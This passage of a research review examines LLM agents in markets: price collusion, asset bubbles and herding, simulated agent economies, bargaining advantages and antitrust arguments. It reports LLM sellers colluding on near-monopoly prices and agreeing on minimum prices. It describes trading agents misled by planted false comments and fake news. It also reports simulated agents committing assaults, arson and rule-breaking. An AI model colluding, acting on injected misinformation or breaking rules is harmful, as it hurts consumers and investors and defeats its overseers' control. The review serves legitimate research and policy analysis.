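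Firms could also produce collusive prompts unintentionally. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had one LLM repeatedly rewrite the instructions that two sellers shared, based on the results of earlier markets. After three rewrites, total profit had barely changed, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The improved instructions also worked in new markets. A company that tuned a single pricing assistant for many competing clients could produce a similar result.

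How LLM sellers receive information can matter more than how their prompts are worded. Bichler and colleagues found that LLMs kept prices high when they saw every past price and set a new one each round. When the LLMs instead received summaries and revised their strategy every 25 rounds, two identical sellers moved towards the competitive price.

Results for different numbers of sellers are hard to compare because the language models also differ. In Keppo and colleagues' market, adding a fourth seller greatly weakened collusion. In Lee's market, four Claude sellers came close to the monopoly price, while four DeepSeek sellers stayed much closer to the competitive price.

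Knowing which company made a model also doesn't predict how it will behave. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both named prices. In Lee's experiment, which used newer and cheaper models and allowed no messages, the order of the two companies was reversed.

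Communication mostly affects how quickly sellers collude. Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds, while Keppo and colleagues' silent pairs took 195 rounds on average to settle. But an agreement reached quickly may not last, as Sol's one-cent price cut shows.

The length of a run alone can determine an experiment's result. Keppo and colleagues' groups of four needed 542 rounds to settle, so an experiment that stopped after 200, as Lee's did, would have recorded no stable price. Simpler learning programs are even slower. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, markets whose sellers learned only from their own profits took at least 100,000 rounds (more than 270 years at one round a day) and as many as 10 million to settle near the competitive price.

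## Bubbles, crashes and herding among LLM traders

Unlike the customers of LLM sellers in the pricing experiments, traders in a financial market can resell what they buy. They may therefore knowingly overpay for an asset if they expect someone else to pay even more later. Prices can then boom and crash without a cartel, a bankruptcy or a dominant firm.

Economists have studied human traders for decades in two standard laboratory markets. In one, the double auction, people usually reach the competitive price within a few rounds. In the other, an asset market, they often produce a bubble and a crash even though everyone can work out what the asset is worth. Researchers have now run both markets with LLM traders.

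### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when someone accepts the best offer on the other side. Most stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith gave each trader a limit, which was the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. Nobody knew anyone else's limit, but prices still moved close to the competitive level.

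In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 11 LLM buyers and 11 LLM sellers. The limits on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at $2.00, so that is the competitive price. If those 12 traders all trade with each other, they gain $7.50 in total, the most the market can produce. Efficiency is the share of this sum that the traders obtain.

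Each run had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the program picked a random trader that had not yet traded in the round. The trader could accept the best offer from the other side or improve on the best offer from its own side. The table shows averages over ten runs for each model. Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
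|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |

In every round, prices were more dispersed for all three models than for people, though the human figures come from a single session. Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, clearly improved with practice.

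The GPT-5.4 traders did badly because they rarely accepted an offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Until then, they improved their offers one cent at a time. Closing a gap of $1.50 this way takes 150 offers, which is half the turns in a round. These markets averaged only two to four trades per round, though the traders might have done better with more turns. Gemini traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they usually traded more, but at scattered prices.

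GPT-5.4 mini also behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller. More than 90 per cent of the sellers' improvements were a single cent, while nearly 40 per cent of the buyers' improvements were more than 25 cents. The limits on the two sides mirror each other, so the difference comes from the model, not the market. It probably helps explain why the average price stayed above $2.00 in all five rounds. If people used this model on both sides of a real market, sellers might gain at the buyers' expense.

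These results also make the evidence on collusion harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues treated high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs that LLM sellers were colluding. Struski and colleagues warn that LLM traders may fail to reach the competitive price even when they are competing, so a price above it is weak evidence of collusion.

### An asset with a known value

The usual test for bubbles comes from a 1988 experiment by Smith and two co-authors. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 per cent interest. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

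A share is worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.70 equals the interest on 14 units of cash. At a price of 28, a buyer gives up 1.40 in interest to receive 0.70 in dividends, and the buyback returns only half the price. The only good reason to pay 28 is the hope of reselling at a higher price. Traders cannot borrow, so they cannot be forced to sell as borrowers are in the leverage cycle.

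Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six LLMs. Each LLM market had 20 copies of the same model. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 away from the true value of 14. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical gap was less than 1. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble and crash, and GPT-3.5 produced a bubble that never burst. Henning and colleagues concluded that LLMs generally trade like textbook investors and are poor substitutes for people.

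Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in a 20-period version and found more bubbles. They told the agents that a share was worth exactly 14, but the average price still rose above 14 before falling back. DeepSeek V3 stayed almost exactly at 14, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were typically off by more than 10. The later Llama 3.3 70B was off by about 0.2.

Two of the models appear in both studies, with very different results:

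| Model | Typical gap from 14, Henning and colleagues | Typical gap from 14, Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The prompts and the number of periods differed, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so the cause is unclear. One experiment isn't enough to show that a model is rational or prone to bubbles.

Ouyang and Sui's agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, the agents more often wrote in their notes that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to someone else later, so they seem to have joined some bubbles knowingly.

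The agents' instructions changed the size of the bubbles. The average price appears to have been about 17 with the standard prompt, 22 when the prompt encouraged agents to ride a bubble, and 15 when it discouraged them. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require trading agents to have calming instructions. A popular trading assistant whose instructions favoured following trends could also make bubbles larger by accident.

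### When forecasts set the price

In another laboratory market, traders only forecast prices, and their forecasts determine what the price will be. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave this task to 15 LLMs, with six agents in each market for 50 periods. The price in each period is

p = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts therefore nearly come true, but the price keeps rising only if forecasts keep rising too. Agents earn more when their forecasts are accurate, even if the price is far above 60.

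Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In the original experiment, people produced bubbles in five of six markets. Among the LLMs, o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think produced one in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40 per cent of runs. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in markets run with GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

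The experimenters did not allow forecasts above 1,000, so the price could not exceed about 955. In the OLMO3-7B-Think markets, the price peaked at about 954 on average. This ceiling probably stopped many of the booms, so the experiment is better evidence of how LLMs inflate a bubble than of why one bursts.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but 26 of the 50 mixed markets had a bubble. In five of these, prices were volatile throughout, usually with several bubbles, and in another six they were calm in the first half and volatile in the second. No outside shock caused the bubbles or the volatility.

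Bubbles could grow in mixed markets because the more cautious models changed their behaviour. Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. The single agent began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini also tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent, and bubbles in its markets rose and fell faster than in Qwen-only markets. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, and its markets rose more slowly.

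This is the opposite of the rigidity in the four-phase story, because if the agents had refused to change their forecasts, they would have held the price down.

Some models may have already known the experiment, since Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and o3 could all identify it from the instructions. Recognition alone doesn't explain the results, because o3 produced bubbles while the other two stayed near the true value. But it makes the calm markets less reassuring, because a real asset has no published true value.

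### Simulated stock markets

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a market more like a real stock exchange, with dividends and an order book that keeps unfilled orders, and gave the LLM traders different strategies. The market produced bubbles and prices that reacted too little to information. Lopez-Lira points out that similar prompts can make agents trade alike, which could affect market stability.

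*TwinMarket* (2025) adds a social network and a news system. Each agent plays an investor with its own personality, and rumours can spread among the agents. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the simulation reproduces booms and busts, crashes caused by news, and beliefs that come true because enough agents act on them.

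TwinMarket's agents play the role of human investors, so a crash among them is evidence about how well LLMs imitate people. Agents told only to maximise profit might behave differently.

### Following the crowd

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. Suppose an asset is worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and each trader has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two traders have favourable tips and buy. The third has an unfavourable tip, which cancels out one of the favourable ones and leaves a 70 per cent chance that the asset is worth 100. If the price is still 50, the third trader should buy despite the unfavourable tip. Every later trader faces the same choice, so the buying can continue even if the asset is worthless.

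Prices that respond to trades can prevent this. After two purchases based on good tips, the asset is worth about 84 on average. If the price has risen to 84, the third trader, who values the asset at 70, should sell.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four LLMs in a herding experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. The LLMs based 61 to 97 per cent of their decisions on their private information, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The LLMs disregarded that information to trade with or against the trend in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals. When the LLMs did so, they usually traded against the trend.

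The LLMs sometimes relied too much on their own information and missed what they could have learned from earlier trades. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the LLMs took more account of earlier trades but were still reluctant to follow the crowd.

When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, the LLMs rarely made decisions that fitted their private information. The traders did not need to copy one another to make this mistake, because they had all learned the opposite association between colours and news.

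### When traders make the same mistake

Hansen and Lee measured imitation, but traders can also move together because they think alike. Anthropic found such conformity outside finance in experiments with copies of one model. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied it among traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

They divide each trader's order into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, the variance of their average is

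(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where N is the number of traders, σ² the variance for one trader, and ρ the average correlation between two traders. The first term shrinks as the market grows, but the second does not.

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios. The variance for one model was 0.021, of which 0.010 could not be averaged away. The average would therefore have a variance of about 0.011 across ten traders and 0.010 across a thousand. If the traders varied independently, the variance for a thousand would be 0.00002.

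The correlation was stronger between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. Using models from several companies may therefore give less protection than it seems to. But the 21 pairs in this analysis came from only seven models, so they are not independent. The remainder also includes reasonable responses to price trends and analysts' opinions as well as error, so two good models could agree because both are right.

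Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed copies of one LLM with traders who bought and sold at random, and gave the LLMs a fairly accurate estimate of the value. The more LLMs there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

The result reversed when every LLM saw eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only LLM traders, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Before the false comments, all the LLMs' orders had moved the price in the right direction. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right only 42 per cent of the time.

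This was an extreme test, because the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. Ross and colleagues also did not test whether people would resist the same comments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less one-sided attack, in which 69 per cent of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision but only 27 per cent changed the trade.

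LLM traders may herd less than people, in the narrow sense of copying other traders, and still crash together. A trader that ignores the crowd adds little stability if thousands of others have read the same false report and drawn the same conclusion.

### Who ends up with the money

Prices boomed and crashed in these experiments, but there was little sign of concentration. In Henning and colleagues' market, a trader who never traded would finish with about 674 units from interest, dividends and the buyback. When six models traded against each other, their average final wealth ranged from 669 to 690. With 24 traders, that gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for wealth of about 417, the lowest value possible.

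Wealth was nearly as equal in Ouyang and Sui's markets. In those with 20 copies of one model, wealth differed most among copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these differences would raise the HHI only from its minimum of 500 to about 508.

Much of this equality comes from the rules. All traders start with the same wealth and receive interest, and none can borrow to make larger bets. In Saxena and colleagues' market, agents own nothing. Gemini 3 Flash earned about 22 per cent of the total against five Qwen agents (an equal share would have been 17 per cent), but its earnings did not give it more influence over later prices. In the leverage models, by contrast, successful funds attracted more money and made larger trades.

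A crash would not necessarily reduce inequality either. If one trader buys ten shares at 28 just before the experimenter buys them back for 14, that trader loses 140 and the sellers keep the money. In the leverage models, a crash removed the leading funds because they had borrowed the most. The laboratory markets have no such mechanism, and no new traders arrive to replace anyone who loses heavily.

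### Live markets and regulators

Regulators' main concern is that many firms will rely on similar models. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that widespread use of AI could make markets more correlated, according to Hansen and Lee. Ross and colleagues cite a similar warning in a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board.

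Existing rules cover trading agents unevenly. Ren and colleagues report that the European Union's securities regulator holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they buy from others and expects them to be able to explain decisions made with AI. In the United States, banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover AI agents.

There is very little evidence from real trading. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade in live markets, but a total of $60,000 is far too little to show how such traders affect prices. To measure herding in live markets, researchers would need to know which orders came from agents and why the agents placed them. Ren and colleagues found no study that records everything needed to reconstruct even one decision by a trading agent. Existing audit trails record what an agent ordered but not its reasons, so it would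 be hard to tell whether two funds sold at the same time because they used similar models or because they both received the same bad news.

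## Whole economies run by LLM agents, and agents that negotiate

In most of the pricing and trading experiments, the experimenter supplied the money that buyers spent. In a whole economy, that money comes from wages and profits, so one firm's troubles can spread to others, as they did in Mark 0. Several teams have built whole economies of LLM agents, and some have run them for months.

### A tourist town in Nepal

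Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated Lakeside, the tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. Its 100 residents are LLM agents that work shifts, buy food, and hold cash and bank balances. Some own businesses and can change their prices and wages. Each step covers an hour, and most runs last two weeks. Money can enter or leave only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. Regmi and colleagues checked the totals at every hour of all 91 accepted runs and found no money missing, so they could trace where extra money went.

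They first varied the number of tourists. In quiet towns one arrived every two hours on average, and in busy towns six arrived every hour. The averages, from eight or nine runs at each level, were:

| | Quiet towns | Busy towns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
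| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

The difference in wages is small enough to be chance. Wages therefore fell from 90 per cent of revenue to 20 per cent, and the businesses kept almost all of the extra money. Regmi and colleagues call this a demand shock, but the figures compare separate towns with steady tourism, none of which went from quiet to busy.

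Money that went directly to residents hardly circulated either. In another nine runs, the government gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen residents on the second day. Thirteen days later, they still held 96.7 per cent of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other residents, or 4 per cent of the grant. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

The longer runs gave different results for inequality. The table reports it as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has nearly all of it.

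| Length | Runs | Correlation between first and last wealth ranking | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the ranking | Final Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

After two weeks, when most studies of this kind stop, the rich agents seemed certain to stay rich. By week 26, almost half of the agents had moved to a different fifth of the ranking, though a random reshuffle would have moved 80 per cent. The Gini coefficient, which, like the HHI, ignores who holds which share, fell much less than the stability of the ranking. The 26-week result comes from a single run, but the ranking was less stable in every 12-week run than in any two-week run.

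### What the preset menus explain

Regmi and colleagues gave 735 of the town's 762 businesses preset menus, with 3,981 priced items in all. The agents used the price-changing tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were sticky by design, and that they have not separated the menus' effect from the agents' own reluctance to change prices.

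If no agent owned more than one business, at least 635 of the 735 businesses with menus had no agent who could change their prices. The 0.3 per cent figure therefore understates how active the actual owners were.

Even an attentive owner may have had no reason to raise prices. If the two water sellers from the first example had twelve times as many customers with the same tastes, the competitive price would still be 6, because each bottle would still cost 2 to supply. More customers push prices up when shops run short of stock or staff. Pokhara shows little sign of such shortages, since about 13 per cent of residents' attempted purchases failed in both quiet and busy towns. Wages probably stayed flat for a similar reason, as businesses served far more tourists without paying for more work. Regmi and colleagues note that neither source of extra revenue has "any mechanical connection to a wage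 or a menu price". Raising the shops' costs would have been a better test of whether prices were rigid.

The evidence that the agents repeated actions that didn't work is clearer. About 97 per cent of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limits how many conversations an agent can have at once. In one run, agents received the message explaining this limit 3,894 times but never measurably reduced their use of the invitation tool. However, a failed invitation doesn't bankrupt an agent, so the agents might still have responded to losses.

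The choice of LLM affected these results more than memory did. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23 per cent and movement between fifths of the ranking rose by 62 per cent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the test used only six matched pairs of runs per condition.

At most, the town shows rigidity without a boom or a collapse. Tourists from outside supplied the growth in demand, and the list of businesses was fixed, so no new ones could open.

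### Towns that lost their population

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, did observe collapses. They put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents need energy to stay alive, can give each other credits, and vote on proposals at a town hall. All five towns had the same rules and roles, and differed only in the LLMs:

| Agents | Alive after 15 days | Level of violence |
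|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme |
| A mixture of all four models | 3 | Medium |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |

All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, after many assaults and fires. Violence cannot fully explain the deaths, because the Gemini agents committed crimes throughout the 15 days and all survived. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or when the others vote to remove it. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so all ten must have died from lack of energy.

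These deaths count as a collapse in the number of active agents, but they were not part of an economic cycle. Akkil and colleagues measured crimes, votes and credits, and their results show no sign that a boom came first or that a dominant seller caused the deaths. Credits were most unequal in the mixed town, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, but that figure compares only the three agents left there.

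The towns also had no working way to recover. Residents could vote to create new agents, but no town succeeded in creating one. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a newcomer called Lux and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Extinction is permanent because an empty town has nobody left to vote.

A collapse among copies of one model may not happen in a mixed population. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when the population was all Grok, and in 0.4 per cent when it included other models. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and found similar outcomes, but their figures come from a single run of each setup.

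### Prices without sellers

AIvilization, the online society built by Fan and colleagues, has been open to the public since August 2025. Its markets neither froze nor spiralled out of control. In one week, the price of fish stayed between 304.4 and 304.8 coins, but over the whole record, apples became 184 times as expensive, transistors became about ten times as expensive, and the price of wood halved.

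The program sets these prices, not the agents. Each good has a pool of stock and money, and the program keeps the amount of stock multiplied by the amount of money constant. If the fish pool holds 100 fish and 1,000 coins, the price is 10 coins per fish. When an agent buys ten fish, the pool must end up with 100,000/90 coins, or about 1,111, so the agent pays about 111 coins and the price rises to about 12.35.

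This rule makes some kinds of failure impossible. The pool always offers to buy and sell, so trade can't stop for lack of a buyer or seller. Prices respond to every trade, and no seller can refuse to lower its price. If a pool is large compared with the trade in that good, its price hardly moves, which may be why the price of fish was so stable. AIvilization is therefore poor evidence about whether LLM sellers would make a market rigid.

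### Gains from trade and the rules that reduce them

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a simulated market for work in which agents set their own terms. Its 25 agents come from five model families, and each starts with $1. In every round, each agent receives two tasks from outside clients and has to hire another agent to do them. The others submit sealed bids. After seeing the finished work, the hirer can pay anywhere from half the bid to the full amount. Everyone can see how much each agent has paid and received.

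After 24 rounds, the trading agents had $166 each on average, compared with $50.50 for agents that had to do all their own tasks. Liu and colleagues describe this as 3.2 times the wealth. Part of the difference comes from their payment formulas, under which clients paid trading agents the full reward even for failed work, but paid self-sufficient agents in proportion to quality, which averaged 46 per cent. Trade did raise average quality, to 55 per cent, but this gain was much smaller than the gain in wealth.

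Several well-meant rules made the market worse. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell from 86 to 67 per cent of the total. Telling agents to be honest increased disputes, because the agents marked down poor work more often. Harsher competition did the broadest damage, worsening every measure that Liu and colleagues tested. The program normally removes the poorest agent every six rounds and adds a copy of the richest, but in the harsher version it removed three agents every three rounds.

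Concentration rose early in Diagon and then levelled off. Agents that started badly could still recover; about a third of those in the poorest quarter at round 6 had left that quarter by round 24. When Liu and colleagues extended the simulation to 48 rounds, disputes increased in the second half, which they attribute to selection making the agents more alike. This resembles the account in which success makes a market fragile, except that the program, rather than the agents, copied the winners, and trade didn't collapse.

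*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested how much cheating a market can withstand. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods. Each agent made one good, needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen then added programs that always cheat, in three batches, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

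The market survived even when the honest agents could only talk and remember who had cheated them. Their average gain fell 11 per cent, from 318 points in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. With an optional mediator that guaranteed delivery by both sides, the gain rose from 359 to 407 points.

Four of the other six arrangements did worse than having no formal rules. Under binding contracts, the agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without them, because they often rejected contracts or let them expire. When agents could pay to punish cheats, their total gain was little more than half of what they gained by talking. Badly designed rules therefore did more harm than the cheats. Because the cheats came from outside the market, even a collapse would not have shown that the market could destroy itself.

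### When one agent controls the work

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, simulate six agents that compete for three paid tasks a day. The agents spend energy every day, earn it only by completing tasks, and drop out when their energy reaches zero. They also hold elections. In six worlds the winner assigns the tasks, and in another six the winner has no power and the program assigns tasks at random.

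Giving the winner control over the tasks increased inequality. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for tasks received and one for energy, and it was 0.085 higher when the winner had real power. Winners gave themselves more of the work. The most frequent winner also held office 55 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when the office was powerless.

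Concentrated control made these small economies more unequal, but it did not make them rigid. The worlds with a powerful winner wasted less work. On average, they had 2.7 fewer days on which tasks went unassigned, and the longest period that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

### How long the economies ran

| Economy | Longest run | Independent runs | Closest match to a phase of the cycle |
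|---|---|---|---|
| Pokhara | 26 weeks | 91, including one of 26 weeks | Rigid wages and possibly prices |
| Emergence World | 15 days | Several per setup, with one reported in detail | Collapse of the population |
| AIvilization | Several months | 1 | Large price rises in some goods |
| Diagon | 48 rounds | 3 of the main version and 1 of each variation | Early concentration |
| Barter market | 200 rounds | 1 for each set of rules | None, only a mild decline |
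| Elected allocator | 25 days | 24, plus one without paid tasks | Concentrated control over work |

None of these economies went through all four phases even once. Their short runs are one reason for caution, since a stable version of Mark 0 took the equivalent of 50 years to settle down. But longer runs would not produce a full cycle unless the economies could also replace dead residents or failed sellers.

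### Bargaining with a stronger model

An economy could also concentrate because some agents bargain better than others. Project Deal, in which Anthropic had agents trade employees' belongings, measured how much people gain when a stronger model represents them.

Anthropic gave each of the 69 participants a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without further human input. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. Participants exchanged goods based on only one copy, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The evidence that a stronger model gives an advantage comes from two other copies, in which each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The deals in those copies were not carried out, so nobody lost money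 because of a weaker agent.

In those two markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each. The average advantages reported earlier, $2.68 for a seller and $2.45 for a buyer, are about an eighth of the $20 average price. Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These estimates could be somewhat too high, because Anthropic did not control who traded with whom, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

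The participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help much. Aggressive sellers got higher prices mainly because they started with higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, supports this result. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. People with weaker agents may therefore be unable to catch up by writing better instructions. But the book market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what their users wanted, so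 a weaker agent that knows its user well might still serve that person better than a stronger agent that doesn't.

### How a bargaining advantage could compound

Anthropic asks whether stronger agents might compound existing inequality, but Project Deal could not test this because participants never used their gains to start another round.

Suppose five traders start with $100 each and earn money by buying and reselling goods. Four use the weaker model and break even, buying and selling at $20. The fifth uses the stronger model and gets the average price advantage from Project Deal, so it buys at $17.55 and sells at $22.68. If it spends all its money on stock every round, its wealth grows by 29 per cent per round. After ten rounds it has about $1,300, and the HHI for the five traders' wealth has risen from 2,000 to about 6,000. If it can trade only one item per round, it gains $5.13 each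 time and finishes with about $151, which raises the HHI to only about 2,070.

The advantage compounds only if richer traders can make more deals or bigger ones. Anthropic's employees would soon have run out of snowboards and old bikes to trade, but a wholesaler with access to a large market would have more room to grow.

The other traders must also lack an equally good agent. In the crowding game run by Chong and colleagues, a stronger model lost its advantage as soon as two or three of the eleven agents used it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design and supply AI agents, which should make good negotiators widely available. Price could still keep smaller traders from using them. If the stronger agent costs an extra $100 a month and earns $5.13 more per item, a trader must resell at least 20 items a month to cover the cost. Larger traders can then buy an advantage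 that helps them grow, and one that is also the first to buy each new model can stay ahead even after its rivals get the older models.

Earning more from each customer doesn't necessarily increase a seller's market share. Participants in Project Deal didn't notice that they had a weaker agent, but shoppers who compare offers can still leave an expensive seller without knowing why it is expensive. That seller may become richer while its share of sales falls. To take over a market, it would do better to bargain with its suppliers and pass some of the savings on to customers.

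Even then, the effect depends on how similar the products are. Suppose one of the two water sellers bargains its cost per bottle down from 2 to 1.75. Because customers have favourite brands, the new competitive prices are about 5.87 and 5.97, and the cheaper seller's share rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. If the bottles were identical, it could take every customer by charging just under 2, a price its rival could not match without making a loss.

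Diagon offers some evidence about what happens when agents with different models keep their earnings from round to round. Agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the most expensive model, tended to be among the poorest, and those on DeepSeek V3.2 among the richest. Claude's reasoning cost about 13 times as much as DeepSeek's, and the DeepSeek agents made much lower bids for work. But every agent in Diagon receives two tasks per round however rich it is, and none can switch to a better model for its own bargaining. A direct test would let agents spend their earnings on more tasks and better bargaining models.

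## Whether monopoly corrects itself

A monopoly can end without a collapse. In the four-phase story, the dominant firm stops adapting and the market collapses with it. Antitrust scholars have long debated whether monopolies end more gradually, as high prices attract new sellers, customers move to them, and output rises. If this usually happens quickly, a market can recover from concentration without a crash, and courts can leave most monopolies alone.

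### The error-cost argument

The law professor Easterbrook (1981) argued that lasting monopoly power should be rare, because a monopolist's profits show other firms where they can make money. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) turned this argument into advice for judges who cannot tell whether a business practice is harmful.

A judge can wrongly permit a practice that harms customers or wrongly condemn one that helps them. Easterbrook thought the harm from wrongly permitting a monopoly would shrink over time, since "Monopoly prices eventually attract entry." But a wrong condemnation sets a precedent that denies the practice to every other firm. Judges are also unlikely to discover the mistake, because a firm accused of a banned practice will usually deny having used it instead of explaining its benefits.

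Suppose that either mistake costs customers 10 a year. If new sellers end the monopoly after 5 years and the bad precedent lasts 20, the two mistakes cost 50 and 200. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost low should condemn the practice only if

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 200,

where p is the probability that the practice is harmful. The judge therefore has to be more than 80 per cent sure. If the monopoly lasts 20 years and the precedent only 10, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. So the argument depends on how long monopolies and precedents actually last.

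Easterbrook accepted that new firms could take a long time to enter a market, and saw speeding up their entry as the main purpose of antitrust. McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, restates the argument and extends it to cartels, which tend to break up because each member gains by cheating. *The Easterbrook Theorem* applies the argument to digital markets and gives it a more modest reading, in which markets don't have to correct themselves perfectly, as long as the lure of monopoly profits limits the harm from monopoly better than the legal system can limit the harm from its own mistakes.

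### How long monopolies and precedents last

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, agrees that easy entry would keep monopolies in check, but sees little reason to think that entry is usually easy. Defenders of self-correction point to General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, which all lost their dominance. Baker replies that such firms generally stayed dominant for decades. Some dominant firms also blocked their challengers, as Microsoft did when it obstructed a rival browser and a programming language that threatened Windows.

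Easterbrook wrote that cartels rarely last five years. Baker cites a study in which 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust cases ended 80 per cent of them, so many would probably have lasted longer otherwise. However, a sample of convicted cartels may miss those that fell apart before anyone noticed them.

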